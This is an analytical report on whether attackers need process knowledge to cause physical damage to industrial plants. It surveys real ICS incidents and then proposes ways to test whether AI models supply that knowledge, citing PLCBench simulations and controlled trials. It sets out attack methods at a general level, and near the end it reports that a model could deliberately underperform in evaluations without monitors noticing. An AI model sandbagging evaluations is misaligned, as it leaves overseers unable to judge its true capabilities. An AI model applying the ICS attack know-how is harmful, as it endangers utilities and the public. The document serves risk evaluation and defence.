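One attack that caused physical damage without any understanding of the plant would refute the claim that such damage requires process comprehension. Several incidents since 2000 are candidates. The harm is usually easier to establish than the attacker's knowledge, because investigators can measure a spill but have to infer what the attacker understood.

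### Sewage in Maroochy Shire

In January 2000 the sewage system of Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, Australia, began to malfunction. Pumps stopped responding, some alarms sounded for no reason and others failed to sound. According to Idaho National Laboratory (2025), the contractor that had installed the control system investigated and concluded that an intruder was causing many of the problems. The intruder was one of the contractor's former engineers, who was sending commands by radio. MITRE's *Maroochy Water Breach* puts the spill at 800,000 litres of raw sewage, which reached parks, rivers and a hotel and harmed marine life. Control Global writes that the engineer had opened the discharge valves remotely 46 times before a traffic stop ended the attacks.

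The engineer had inside knowledge of the process but may not have needed much of it to cause damage, since anyone can guess that sewage will overflow if the pumps don't move it. Abrams and Weiss, in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, describe the attack as targeted and carried out by a knowledgeable person, which seems to support the importance of process comprehension. But the engineer's experience probably mattered most for reaching the pumping stations and sending them commands they would accept.

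### Two steelworks

In December 2014 Germany's federal information security office, the BSI, reported that intruders had moved from a steelworks' office network into its production network. Control components failed more and more often, until staff could not shut down a blast furnace in the normal way, and the plant suffered massive damage. The BSI said the attackers had detailed knowledge of industrial controls and production processes. Its account is only a few sentences long, does not name the works, and leaves open whether the attackers meant to damage the furnace. Because a furnace full of molten iron cannot simply stop, intruders who disabled controllers with little knowledge of the process might have had the same result.

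In June 2022 a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow said it had attacked three Iranian steel companies. It published video that appears to show a fire on the factory floor at one of them, Khuzestan Steel, shortly after workers had left the area. The group said it had taken care to protect bystanders. The company's chief executive said staff had foiled the attack. Many analysts suspect that a government, most likely Israel's, was behind the group. If the video is genuine, the attackers were able to cause damage and could probably watch the plant, but nobody has shown how much they knew about making steel.

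### Water, heat and meat

In other cases the attackers used a plant's controls much as its staff would. In January 2024 hackers made the water system overflow in Muleshoe, Texas, a town of about 5,000 people. Rep. Fallon's office says tens of thousands of gallons ran out of the water tower within two hours. City officials shut the system down and ran it by hand. According to The Texas Tribune's *Rural Texas towns report cyberattacks that caused one water system to overflow* (2024), the city manager said the disinfection system still worked and the public was never in danger.

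In April 2025 hackers opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, Norway. ArcticToday reports that it released 500 litres a second for four hours, or 7.2 million litres in total, nine times the volume of the Maroochy spill. It did no known damage because the water was clean and, according to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Breach Norwegian Dam, Open Water Valves for 4 Hours* (2025), the river below could carry it. The attackers may not have known that, and they may not have cared, since the head of Norway's security police said that states use such groups to show what they could do, according to SecurityWeek's *Norwegian Police Say Pro-Russian Hackers Were Likely Behind Suspected Sabotage*.

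Cyber Army of Russia Reborn (CARR), a hacktivist group, claimed the Muleshoe attack. The Justice Department alleges that Russian military intelligence founded, funded and directed the group, which at times had more than 100 members, some of them juveniles. According to the indictment, its attacks on drinking water systems in several US states damaged controls and spilled hundreds of thousands of gallons of water. In November 2024 it allegedly attacked a meat processing plant in Los Angeles, spoiling thousands of pounds of meat and causing a leak of ammonia, a poisonous refrigerant. In December 2025, the only person then charged over CARR's attacks pleaded not guilty, ABC 17 News reported.

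The Los Angeles attack is the best of these counterexamples, if the allegations are right. The FBI, CISA and NSA describe CARR and similar groups as lacking engineering knowledge and often trying to identify their victims only after an intrusion, when they still frequently name the wrong one. Attackers who don't know which plant they are in can hardly have studied its process. However, the public account doesn't cover what the attackers did at the meat plant or whether they intended the leak, and a Russian officer allegedly advised CARR on what kinds of victims to choose.

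More cases of this kind may exist. Meduza's *Russia-linked hackers are exploiting poorly secured industrial systems to sabotage factories, utilities* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that found equipment damage (burst pipes), spoiled food and fires at Western sites. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Low-skill pro-Russian hackers sabotage Western plants, water utilities* (2026) covers the same investigation and describes volunteers who target utilities in 20 NATO countries.

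The attack behind the January 2024 heating outage in Lviv, Ukraine, was more elaborate. Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara (2024), in *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems*, report that attackers made the heating system's controllers give false measurements, so the system ran incorrectly and customers lost heat in sub-zero weather. Repairs took almost two days. Graham and colleagues, who work for Dragos, say the outage affected more than 600 apartment buildings, but Ukraine's security service told The Record (*FrostyGoop malware left 600 Ukrainian households without heat this winter*) that it affected more than 600 households, which would be far fewer people.

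Dragos believes the attackers used FrostyGoop, a program that reads and changes values in any device that uses a certain open protocol. The program isn't specific to heating. But the attackers may have been in the network for nine months, long enough to learn what false readings would do, so their use of a generic tool doesn't show that they knew little about the process. They did not try to destroy the controllers.

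A famous case in Oldsmar, Florida, is poor evidence for either side because it harmed nobody and may not have been an attack. In February 2021, officials there announced that an intruder had sharply raised the amount of lye going into the town's drinking water and that an operator had immediately reversed the change. The FBI later said it could not confirm that anyone had broken in, and a former city manager blamed an employee's mistake. Control Global adds that the control system could not have delivered the reported setting.

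### The Aurora test and reusable knowledge

In March 2007 engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, working for the US Department of Homeland Security, wrecked a large diesel generator by sending commands to its controls. The test, known as Aurora, became public later that year when CNN broadcast video of the machine shaking and smoking.

The engineers chose the machine, knew how it worked and faced no operators trying to stop them, so the test is not an example of harm caused with little knowledge. It is still relevant because the weakness came from physics that many large rotating machines share. A generator has to turn in step with the grid it supplies, or it comes under great mechanical stress. Someone who learns how to exploit this at one site therefore also learns something about many others.

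That changes how much work an attack takes. Suppose, with invented figures, that learning how to damage a machine takes 12 months and getting into each site takes one. If each site requires different knowledge, ten attacks take 10 × (12 + 1) = 130 months of work. If the same knowledge works everywhere, they take 12 + (10 × 1) = 22 months. Green and colleagues argued in 2017 that an attacker must acquire process comprehension afresh for each site, which is closer to the first case.

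In practice an attacker would be somewhere between the two. An attacker who knows about a shared weakness still wouldn't know which device at a given site controls the generator, or whether the owner has fitted protection against this kind of damage. Defenders can reuse knowledge too, because one protective device can suit many machines. The basic idea has been public since 2007, but no publicly confirmed attack has destroyed a generator this way. Something other than ignorance of the idea must have held attackers back since then, such as lack of access, local protections or lack of will to try.

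### Breaking the controllers

An attacker can also cause physical damage by ruining the computers that control a process, without manipulating the process itself. On 29 December 2025, attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national incident response team, describes how they corrupted or erased the software that several kinds of device need to run. At two sites, the devices included protective relays, the type of equipment that the Kyiv attackers had tried to disable in 2016. According to SecurityWeek, some of the devices were permanently damaged.

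The farms kept generating electricity after their grid operators lost contact with them and could no longer control them remotely, because the turbines and panels did not depend on that link. CERT Polska notes that the attackers had enough access that there was a risk of them interrupting generation too, though losing all 30 farms would not have made the Polish grid unstable.

This counts as equipment damage as defined earlier, since something physical needed repair or replacement, and it took almost no understanding of how a wind farm works. The attackers did have to know the devices. They corrupted a copy of one manufacturer's software, which they had probably obtained elsewhere. Like knowledge of the Aurora weakness, that knowledge can be reused at every site with the same product. Many of the devices still had factory-set passwords, which made the attack much easier.

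A controller is usually cheaper and quicker to replace than a turbine. But its failure can cause worse damage if the process needs active control to stay safe, as the German blast furnace apparently did. An attacker who knows only the controller cannot predict whether this will happen, because it depends on the plant.

On the same day, attackers stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a Polish heat and power plant serving 50,000 residents. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how they first explored the plant's network for about a week. The attackers then stopped controllers and locked staff out of them with a password. Operators wiped the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, and customers kept their heat and electricity. The attackers had learned where important controllers were, but they failed to reach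 some motor drives because their exploration was incomplete. The report gives no indication that they tried to overstress the turbine, and stopping its controller left it safely shut down.

### Extortion without understanding the plant

Criminals who want a ransom don't need to cause physical damage as long as the victim believes they can. In an ordinary ransomware attack, they encrypt the victim's data and sell the victim the key. This works less well on a PLC, because engineers can replace the device and reload its program, much as the Polish operators did.

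Derbyshire, Green and colleagues (2023), in *Dead Man's PLC*, designed an attack that makes this kind of repair dangerous. (Benjamin Green also helped to coin "process comprehension".) The plant keeps running normally while its controllers monitor one another. If staff tamper with a controller or miss the ransom deadline, the controllers stop running their usual programs and switch on everything they control. The attacker doesn't need a damage scenario because the threat is to the whole plant.

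The researchers set this up in 45 minutes on a testbed with three controllers and one engineer's computer. They spent most of that time understanding the equipment and configuring the first controller. The controllers reacted as intended when someone disconnected one, when the deadline passed, and when the "victim" paid. The researchers knew the testbed's technology well, and they assumed the attacker already had access to the engineer's computer. They checked the signals the controllers sent but did not test whether those signals would have broken anything.

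Derbyshire and colleagues criticise earlier designs for ignoring how much process comprehension even a simple industrial attack requires, and they do not claim to have eliminated that need themselves. Their own attacker has to learn which controllers exist, how they communicate and how their programs run, and can get all of this from the engineer's computer. This knowledge covers much of the computational half of the 2017 definition but almost none of the physical half. They add that an attacker who understood the process better could do more harm, and that a victim could escape the version they tested by shutting the plant down safely.

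Without that better knowledge, neither the extortionist nor the plant can be sure what the threatened attack would do, though the plant's engineers are better placed to judge. If they know that the safety system and relief valves would cope, they can refuse to pay and accept an outage. If they aren't sure, or if even a brief disturbance would be very expensive, they may pay even if the attacker doesn't know what the plant makes.

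### The cases side by side

The table sorts the incidents by their most serious outcome. "Normal functions" means that the attackers used controls designed for the plant's own staff, which require some knowledge but also supply much of it. If an operator screen labels a valve and shows the water level, an attacker has less mapping to do.

| Case | Most serious outcome | Apparent source of knowledge |
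|---|---|---|
| Norwegian dam, 2025 | Nuisance | Normal functions |
| Muleshoe water tower, 2024 | Nuisance, with water lost | Normal functions |
| Lviv heating, 2024 | Outage | Normal functions, perhaps with months of study |
| Polish heat and power plant, 2025 | Outage | Normal functions of the controllers |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Equipment damage, to control devices | None of the process; knowledge of the devices |
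| Aurora test, 2007 | Equipment damage | Physics common to many machines |
| German steel mill, reported 2014 | Equipment damage | Disputable; the BSI inferred detailed knowledge |
| Iranian steelworks, 2022 | Equipment damage, by the attackers' account | Unknown |
| Los Angeles meat plant, 2024 | Spoiled goods and an ammonia leak, allegedly | None evident |
| Maroochy sewage, 2000 | Pollution | Insider |

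The four outcomes do not cover every kind of physical harm. Pollution and spoiled goods, for example, may involve neither broken equipment nor an injured person. The Lviv outage could easily have harmed people, since a heating failure in freezing weather is dangerous even if no pipes are damaged.

### Does the bottleneck claim survive?

Defenders of the claim can point out that most of these attacks caused only outages or nuisances, and that the damaging ones relied on inside knowledge or on weaknesses shared by many machines. Official assessments partly support this view. In 2024, CISA judged that hacktivists posed a physical threat mainly to insecure and badly configured systems.

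The reply works for the Norwegian dam and for Lviv. It also works for Aurora, but the knowledge needed there carries over from one plant to the next, which makes it a much weaker barrier than knowledge an attacker has to rebuild each time.

The claim that process comprehension is the bottleneck for physical damage does not fit the Polish wind farms, unless control devices are not counted as equipment. It also does not fit the Los Angeles plant or the burst pipes, where the attackers seem to have had no inside knowledge or special understanding of the machinery. Public evidence on those cases is thin, but it is consistent with the US agencies' finding that such groups have sometimes caused physical damage.

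The reply also risks becoming impossible to refute. Every attacker knows something about the process, if only that a tank overflows when water keeps coming in. If that counts as process comprehension, the claim is true of every attack and can't be used to judge how hard attacks are. The term is useful only if it means knowledge that most intruders lack, and the attackers at Muleshoe needed very little of that.

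The damage an attack causes depends as much on the process as on the attacker's knowledge of it. Stopping the controllers at the Polish heat and power plant left a turbine idle. When controls failed at the German steelworks, nobody could shut down a furnace properly. An outage at a refrigerated warehouse also soon causes losses. An attacker who knows only how to stop equipment can therefore do real damage at a plant that has no safe way to stop, and may find such a plant by luck.

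Physical damage therefore does not always require process knowledge. But to reliably cause a particular, serious physical harm at a plant whose protections work, an attacker must understand either the process or a weakness that the plant's machines share with machines elsewhere. Attackers without such understanding can still cause outages, ruin controllers and occasionally do unplanned damage, especially at poorly protected sites.

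This claim is broader than what Green and colleagues argued in 2017, because it also covers attacks that nobody tries to conceal. No known attacker has repeatedly caused serious damage at well-protected plants without understanding their processes, but few are known to have tried, which is partly why the claim still stands.

### Few cases, and why damage is rare

Ten incidents in 25 years, one of them a planned test, are weak evidence for any general rule. Graham and colleagues counted FrostyGoop as only the ninth known malicious program designed for industrial control systems.

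Some attacks are never recorded. The owner of the Polish heat and power plant first blamed the stoppage on a contractor's engineers, who were doing maintenance at the time. CERT Polska treated it as a possible attack only because it knew of similar events that day. It published the case just over six months after its first report. Companies elsewhere may have blamed a worn part or a technician's mistake and investigated no further. Crude attacks are easier to recognise than careful ones, so skilled attackers might be more common among undetected cases than among known ones.

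The record also includes attacks that don't belong in it. According to the FBI, CISA and NSA, hacktivists regularly exaggerate or invent their results. The Oldsmar incident was a standard example of a cyberattack on drinking water for two years before doubts about it became widely known.

The absence of injuries also provides only limited reassurance. Suppose that a hundred break-ins by hacktivists had hurt nobody. If each had the same independent chance of causing an injury, that chance could still be 3 per cent. At that rate, a hundred break-ins would cause no injuries about one time in twenty.

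Even a complete list of damaging attacks would not explain why damage is rare. The main alternative to lack of knowledge is deterrence. Attackers who could cause damage may hold back because they fear the response, since a state that destroyed another country's refinery might face sanctions, a counterattack or war. Counting damaging attacks can't show which explanation is right, because both can produce the same number. If attackers know too little, they might make twenty attempts with a 5 per cent chance of success each, which would produce one success on average. Two attempts with a 50 per cent chance each, by capable attackers who are usually deterred, would produce the same average.

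Deterrence should hardly affect the hacktivist groups, which attack constantly and, according to the US agencies, intend to cause physical damage. Indictments and rewards have not visibly stopped them, yet most of their attacks still end in only a temporary loss of the operator's screen. Fear of punishment does not explain such limited results, so a lack of knowledge or skill is the better explanation for these groups.

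Russia's military hackers have had little reason for restraint in Ukraine since the 2022 invasion, yet their known attacks on the grid have aimed at outages rather than lasting damage. This suggests that deterrence is not the whole explanation, though missiles may have made it unnecessary to cause such damage by computer.

For capable states outside open war, the evidence could reflect either limited process knowledge or a decision to hold back. Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group found inside American infrastructure, has collected engineering documents but is not known to have damaged anything. It might not understand the documents, or it might be saving them for a conflict. Predatory Sparrow claims to have protected bystanders, which, if true, suggests it could have done more harm and chose not to.

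The two explanations may apply to different attackers. The groups most willing to cause damage tend to know least about industrial processes, while the states that know most usually have reasons to hold back. If so, making process knowledge easier to get would most increase the danger from groups that are already trying to cause damage.

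## How can a test measure whether AI supplies the missing knowledge?

Many tests of AI models as attackers measure how far a model can get into a computer network. One example is the Cyber Weapon Index in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) by Booz Allen, an American consulting firm that sells cyber defence. The firm set 18 models, one at a time, to attack a live office network and scored their progress through seven stages, from scouting the network to gaining an administrator's control of it. Half of each score came from a separate test of finding flaws in software. Neither test required a model to know how physical equipment, such as a pump, works.

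Such a score is still relevant to a plant's security, since attackers often have to cross an office network first and can find engineers' documents there. But if causing physical damage requires access, comprehension and execution, the score mostly measures the ability to gain access.

### Grant access, then score understanding

Results are hard to interpret when a test requires the model to break in, understand the plant and then cause harm, although such a test looks more realistic. Suppose a model reaches the control network in 10 of 100 attempts and harms the simulated process in 2 of those 10. The other 90 attempts ended too early to test its understanding of the plant. Two successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate of about 6 to 51 per cent. If the assessor instead starts all 100 attempts inside the control network and 20 succeed, the range narrows to between 13 and 29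 per cent.

The amount of access the assessor grants the model matters. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes cyber ranges in which the model starts with a foothold in a small, undefended company network. The model therefore has to do a lot of ordinary hacking before it faces any question about a physical process.

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) starts much closer to the process. Its agent, an AI model that acts through software tools, gets the network address of a PLC, a description of the process and a harmful condition to bring about. The agent has to work out how to communicate with the PLC and which data points matter. The researchers record six milestones: finding the PLC's service, reading data, changing any value, changing a value that the process uses, pushing the process into a warning state,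 and holding the harmful condition for a set time. In 62 of 240 runs, the agent changed a value that the process uses but did not hold the harmful condition for the set time. A test that counted accepted commands would have scored those runs as successes.

An average over many tasks can mislead in the same way. *CritBench* (2026) has 81 tasks about digital electricity substations. Its easier levels mostly involve finding devices and collecting data, while tasks that change the state of the physical process are in the harder levels. A model could get a respectable average by listing equipment, so assessors should report the levels separately. They should also separate the parts of process comprehension, because a model may know how pumps behave in general and still misread which pump a data point controls.

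### Questions, documents and hazard studies

The cheapest design is a written test marked by process engineers. An assessor can ask each new model hundreds of questions across many industries. *IndustrialKnowEval* (2026) tested 18 widely used models with questions that require different kinds of thinking. It argues that industrial knowledge is more than factual definitions, and that older benchmarks reveal little about how well a model reasons with that knowledge.

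A good question requires the model to predict how a process will behave. For the invented tank of water, an engineer could ask how long operators would have between the alarm and the trip. A second question could reduce the tank's floor area to a tenth, and a third could add a working level controller, which would keep the water below the alarm level. A model that had only learned a stock answer would get the first question right and the others wrong.

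Written questions mostly test general engineering, so a high score may show only that AI supplies the part of process comprehension that was already widely available. Each question also supplies the relevant facts, whereas an attacker has to find them among thousands of files.

A second test gives the model files that an intruder might steal, such as a piping diagram, a controller program, operator screen files and written procedures, and asks it to explain the plant. Of the written tests, this comes closest to what Green and colleagues meant by process comprehension, because it covers the site's design, the mapping from data points to equipment, and the safeguards. The most useful questions require combining two documents. For example, the check valves on the Lancaster rig were missing from the controller's program, so a question about them would require a second document. An assessor can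 also introduce a contradiction between two documents to see whether the model notices.

Test documents tend to be tidier than real ones, which may be out of date. A model may also fail because it can't read a drawing, even if it would understand the same plant from a written list of parts. Replacing the drawing with the list in some attempts would show whether the model has trouble reading the drawing or understanding the plant.

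Asking for an attack plan would test understanding more directly, but a good answer would be dangerous. Process engineers already use the same reasoning defensively. In a hazard and operability study, a team works through a plant section by section and asks what would happen if flow were too high, too low, absent or reversed. They record the causes, consequences and safeguards.

An assessor can set a model the same exercise and compare its answer with a human team's. Suppose the team found 40 hazards, and the model lists 50, including 30 of the team's. Engineers check the other 20 and accept 5 as real hazards that the team missed. The model has found 75 per cent of the team's hazards, and 70 per cent of its own list is correct. Both percentages count a minor hazard, such as a puddle, the same as a serious one, such as an explosion, so the markers should score the most serious hazards separately.

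Hazard analysis is safer to test than attack planning, but it is a different skill. Hazard studies usually assume that one thing goes wrong at a time, by accident, whereas an attacker can interfere with a device and its backup together. The studies also don't cover how to hide the cause from operators. A model could therefore write an excellent hazard study and still plan attacks badly. The test could also underrate a model that leaves out most of the routine entries but might still spot the one hazard an attacker needs.

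### Simulated plants

Assessors can use a simulator to score physical consequences instead of written answers. Zhou and colleagues connected four commercial PLCs to simulated processes and scored each run by applying fixed rules to recorded network traffic and process readings, ignoring the agent's own account of its progress.

Beforehand, they also let each process run for an hour without interference to confirm that the harmful condition did not arise by itself. They then ran their own script to confirm that someone who knew the system could cause the condition. Without this second check, a failed run might only mean that the task was impossible.

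In PLCBench, the agent's instructions specify the harmful condition. The agent has to find a way to reach that condition, but it doesn't have to work out what would harm the plant. The test therefore covers the discovery and control stages of an attack and largely skips the damage stage.

A high score does not prove understanding either. The agent may take up to 100 actions, so it can change a value, watch the readings and try again, with no operator there to notice. Testers could ask for a written prediction before each change and score the predictions. They could also allow only one attempt, as Esquivel-Vargas and colleagues did.

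Simulators also let assessors change what the agent knows without changing its access. Zhou and colleagues repeated 90 runs with more detailed readings from the process. Among runs in which the agent changed a relevant value, the share in which it then maintained the harmful condition rose from 44 to 64 per cent. A test of process comprehension needs this kind of comparison, because better hacking cannot explain the difference.

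### People with and without AI

To measure uplift, an assessor has to compare people who have an AI model with similar people who don't. In a controlled trial, the organisers assign volunteers to the two groups at random, because people who choose to use AI may already be better or worse at the task. Both groups get the same task and the same amount of time, and the markers do not know which group an answer came from.

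The volunteers should resemble the attackers of concern. Hackers with no process training would suit a test about hacktivists, and engineers with no hacking experience would suit one about insiders. Results from computer science students may not apply to either group.

Trials have practical limits. A volunteer may give a day or a week to a task that Fink and McKenzie think takes real attackers months or years. The model tested may be out of date by the time the organisers publish. Ordinary search engines now use AI to write answers, so it is also getting harder to arrange a group without AI. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) avoids this problem in principle by comparing a model's help with the tools available in 2021, but recreating the internet of 2021 for volunteers would be difficult.

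A trial that varies only AI help cannot show which part of process comprehension the model supplied. If the organisers also vary whether volunteers have the site's documents, there are four groups. All four start with the same access to the controllers of an invented plant, and volunteers succeed if they correctly explain the plant's main hazards and safeguards. The success rates below are also invented.

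| | No site documents | Site documents |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5% | 15% |
| AI | 10% | 45% |

Statisticians call this a factorial design. Each comparison isolates something different:

| Comparison | Difference | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Documents against none, without AI | 10 points | What people can learn from the files unaided |
| AI against none, without documents | 5 points | General engineering knowledge from the model |
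| AI against none, with documents | 30 points | Help with reading and combining the site's files, plus general knowledge |
| The 30 points minus the 5 | 25 points | How much more the model helps people who have the files |

The last figure is the interaction. When it is large, as here, the model mainly helps people use documents to understand the process. That would matter most for intruders such as Volt Typhoon, who have already collected engineering files, and restricting access to those files would remain a good defence. If both AI groups had scored 45 per cent instead, the files would add nothing for people with the model, and restricting access would do little to stop them. A fifth group, in which the model works alone, would show whether the human contributes anything.

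### Two successes against seven

Suppose the organisers can afford only the two groups with documents, and recruit 20 people for each. If 2 people succeed without AI and 7 succeed with it, the success rate rises from 10 to 35 per cent, an uplift of 25 percentage points.

Luck could also produce a gap like that, because a few capable people might have landed in the same group. Fisher's exact test calculates how likely this is if AI makes no difference. It assumes that the same nine people would have succeeded anyway, and that the random draw alone decided which group each of them joined. The probability that exactly k of the nine join the group without AI is

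P(k) = C(20, k) × C(20, 9 − k) / C(40, 9)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r people from n. For k = 0, 1 and 2, the probabilities are 0.0006, 0.0092 and 0.0539, which add up to about 0.064. A gap this large in the opposite direction is equally likely, so the total, called the p-value, is about 0.13. If AI made no difference, a trial like this would produce a gap of at least this size about one time in eight. By convention, researchers want that to be less than one time in twenty. With 2 successes in the first group, the second would have needed 9 to meet the convention.

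A 95 per cent confidence interval for the uplift, calculated by Newcombe's method, runs from about −1 to 48 percentage points. The trial is therefore compatible with no effect or a very large one, so it does not show that AI was useless. "No statistically significant uplift" would be a correct summary, but it would falsely reassure a careless reader.

The trial was too small from the start. If the true success rates are 10 and 35 per cent, 20 people in each group give only about a 36 per cent chance of a significant result. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

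n = (1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p is their average. The constants correspond to the one-in-twenty convention and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. For rates of 10 and 35 per cent, n is 43. Fisher's test is more cautious and needs about 50. To detect a rise from 10 to 20 per cent, which would still double the number of successful attackers, the formula gives about 200 people in each group. The interaction is harder still, because errors from all four groups add up. Detecting an interaction takes roughly four times as many people in total as detecting a simple difference of the same size.

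Few organisers could find hundreds of suitable volunteers, but they can learn more from a small trial by giving partial credit for each kind of knowledge instead of a single pass or fail, or by having each person work on several plants, some with AI and some without. Repeated attempts on one plant still aren't independent evidence about plants in general, so a trial with a thousand volunteers and one imaginary refinery would mainly provide evidence about that refinery. To allow for this, Zhou and colleagues group all repeat runs on the same combination of PLC and process when they calculate their margins of error.

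The one-in-twenty convention may also be the wrong standard for a safety decision, because it limits false alarms, and a missed danger could do more harm. Organisers could instead decide in advance to treat a model as low-risk only if the top of the confidence interval is below, say, 10 points. The model in the invented trial would not qualify, because the top of its interval is 48 points.

### Expert judgement

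Assessors who can't run a large trial can ask specialists how much a model would help an attacker. Companies already use expert judgment in their decisions. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cited expert assessments alongside test results when the company announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, then an unreleased model.

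Experts can consider factors that no simulator includes, such as old equipment or a night shift that ignores alarms, and can give an opinion within days of an AI model becoming available. Their estimates are more useful if each expert first gives one in private, then hears the others' reasons and revises it. A few questions with known answers help show whose estimates deserve more weight.

Asking experts to estimate how much AI helps an attacker risks circular reasoning, because the claim that process knowledge is scarce already rests mainly on expert judgement. Experts who believe that claim will expect a large uplift from any model that appears to have such knowledge. Many specialists also know either hacking or process engineering much better than the other, and may misjudge the difficulty of the field they know less well. Showing a panel the model's answers and asking what is missing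 from them should give better results than asking about AI in general.

### Why a score can mislead

Published simulators are convenient, but they may appear in a model's training data. Several papers report which sensors of the Tennessee Eastman process are best to attack, and PLCBench's system of four connected tanks is a laboratory exercise that Karl Henrik Johansson described in 2000. A model that can recall such material has useful knowledge, but its score would overstate how well it can handle an unfamiliar plant.

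OpenAI had a similar worry about its tests of hacking skill. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100 per cent on the public benchmark ExploitBench, so the company built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Industrial tests could likewise use an invented plant, or a published one with its pipes and control loops changed so that remembered answers become wrong. If a model scored much lower on the altered plant than on the original, that would suggest it had relied more on memory than on understanding.

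Simulators also do not model physical damage fully. PLCBench leaves out broken equipment, effects on the rest of a plant and operators' reactions. Holding a simulated tank in an unsafe state does not show that a real tank would burst, because a relief valve might open or the metal might withstand the pressure. Reports should describe the condition the AI model reached and leave engineers to judge what it would do to real equipment. A simulation can also understate the harm if it stops as soon as it reaches a limit, because it does not show how much worse the condition would have become.

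Zhou and colleagues count a refusal as a failed run, which is sensible for estimating how much a released model would help someone who asked it openly, but is a poor measure of what the model knows. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 runs and succeeds in 15. Its success rate is 15 per cent of all runs but 25 per cent of those it attempted, and assessors should report both. Refusals can also differ between versions of a model. Booz Allen found that OpenAI's general model refused a task that called for stealth, while a version adapted for cybersecurity carried it out.

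Weak elicitation may be the easiest way to underestimate a model. When Booz Allen ranked 18 models without any supporting software, Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th. It scored 13, against 80 for the leader, Claude Mythos, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen then paired Sonnet with an attack harness, software that gives a model tools, memory and feedback, and reported that it rivalled Mythos. The report gives no index score for that combination, and The Next Web notes that the firm launched a product for disrupting AI attackers at the same time. Even so, the finding suggests that ranking models by their performance without a harness can be misleading.

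A model's score also depends on how much computing it is allowed to use. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) on each of its shorter tasks so that it can compare results over time, and acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do. On its cyber ranges, it allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that. In a test of process comprehension, good elicitation might also mean giving the model equipment manuals and a simulator to check its ideas in. A low score without such help doesn't show the best the model could do.

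A model might do badly on a test on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform in evaluations when instructed to, without the company's monitors noticing. That is not evidence that it does so uninstructed. OpenAI's framework recommends eliciting the model's full ability despite any deliberate underperformance or, if that fails, making a cautious upper estimate of that ability.

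Finally, the markers can be wrong. An engineer who has spent 20 years in oil refining may reject a correct answer about a paper mill, or accept a fluent wrong one. Each answer should have at least two markers, one of whom knows that kind of plant. Their rate of agreement can overstate their reliability, because some agreement happens by chance. If two markers each pass 80 per cent of answers, they will agree on 68 per cent by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so agreement on 84 per cent is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

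### Dangerous questions and answers

A good answer to some of these tasks would help an attacker, and so could a detailed question. Using a fictional plant removes much of the danger, because a correct account of its pipes and data points is useless at any real plant. Giving an existing site a new name would not be enough.

An invented plant offers less protection when a weakness is common to a type of machine, as in the Aurora test. Assessors can leave such weaknesses out. They can also end the task after the model identifies a hazard and the safeguard against it, but before it describes how to defeat the safeguard. The test then covers less of what an attacker needs but is still informative.

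Markers need to see the full answers, but published results can leave them out and give scores for each kind of knowledge. The organisers can keep the full records on isolated computers and decide in advance who may read them and when to delete them. Trials with people need more care, because volunteers remember what they learn. Organisers can screen applicants and give volunteers defensive tasks.

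Zhou and colleagues used their own PLCs on an isolated network and simulated the processes so that nothing could break. They plan to publish the process models, the scoring rules, cleaned-up prompts and the results of each run. They will withhold attack scripts, successful sequences of commands and complete records of attacks on particular targets. They acknowledge that even the prompts, tools and process models could save an attacker some work. Other researchers will be able to rerun a version that needs no hardware, but they won't be able to fully check the results from the real PLCs. A trusted outside body could examine the withheld records. Keeping test material private also makes the results more accurate, since models are less likely to have seen it in training.

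Organisers also need a plan for answers that would be dangerous outside the test. During one of OpenAI's tests, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown software flaws, which the company said it was reporting to the software's maintainers. A test on commercial industrial controllers could also uncover unknown flaws, and manufacturers may take years to fix them in equipment already in use.

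### What risk thresholds ask for

AI companies set capability thresholds in advance and promise stronger safeguards when a model crosses them. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has two for cybersecurity. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of important software flaws. It reaches "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions without human guidance:

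- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

Neither threshold mentions physical processes. Industrial systems appear only in the explanation of why Critical matters, which warns that one actor could cause a catastrophe by hacking "military or industrial systems". The framework treats skill at exploiting software as enough to create that danger, and requires no evidence that the model understands what those systems do. The second condition could involve process comprehension if the goal were to damage a plant. But a model can also meet it by taking over an office network, and doesn't need to meet it at all if it meets the first.

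In September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach Critical. The announcement cited tests of exploiting software, including attacks on a well-defended browser and operating system, and mentioned no test involving a plant. The software tests were sufficient under the framework's wording. They are strong evidence that AI can help attackers break into computer systems, but almost no evidence about whether it can explain to them how a refinery works.

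OpenAI's biological and chemical threshold is closer to what a test of process comprehension would need. A model reaches High in this category if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what 2021 tools could provide, that enables them to create known threats. OpenAI says the category includes access to expert knowledge and help with laboratory work. A matching industrial threshold might be whether a model enables hackers without engineering training to understand a plant well enough to damage it. The factorial trial would provide direct evidence on this.

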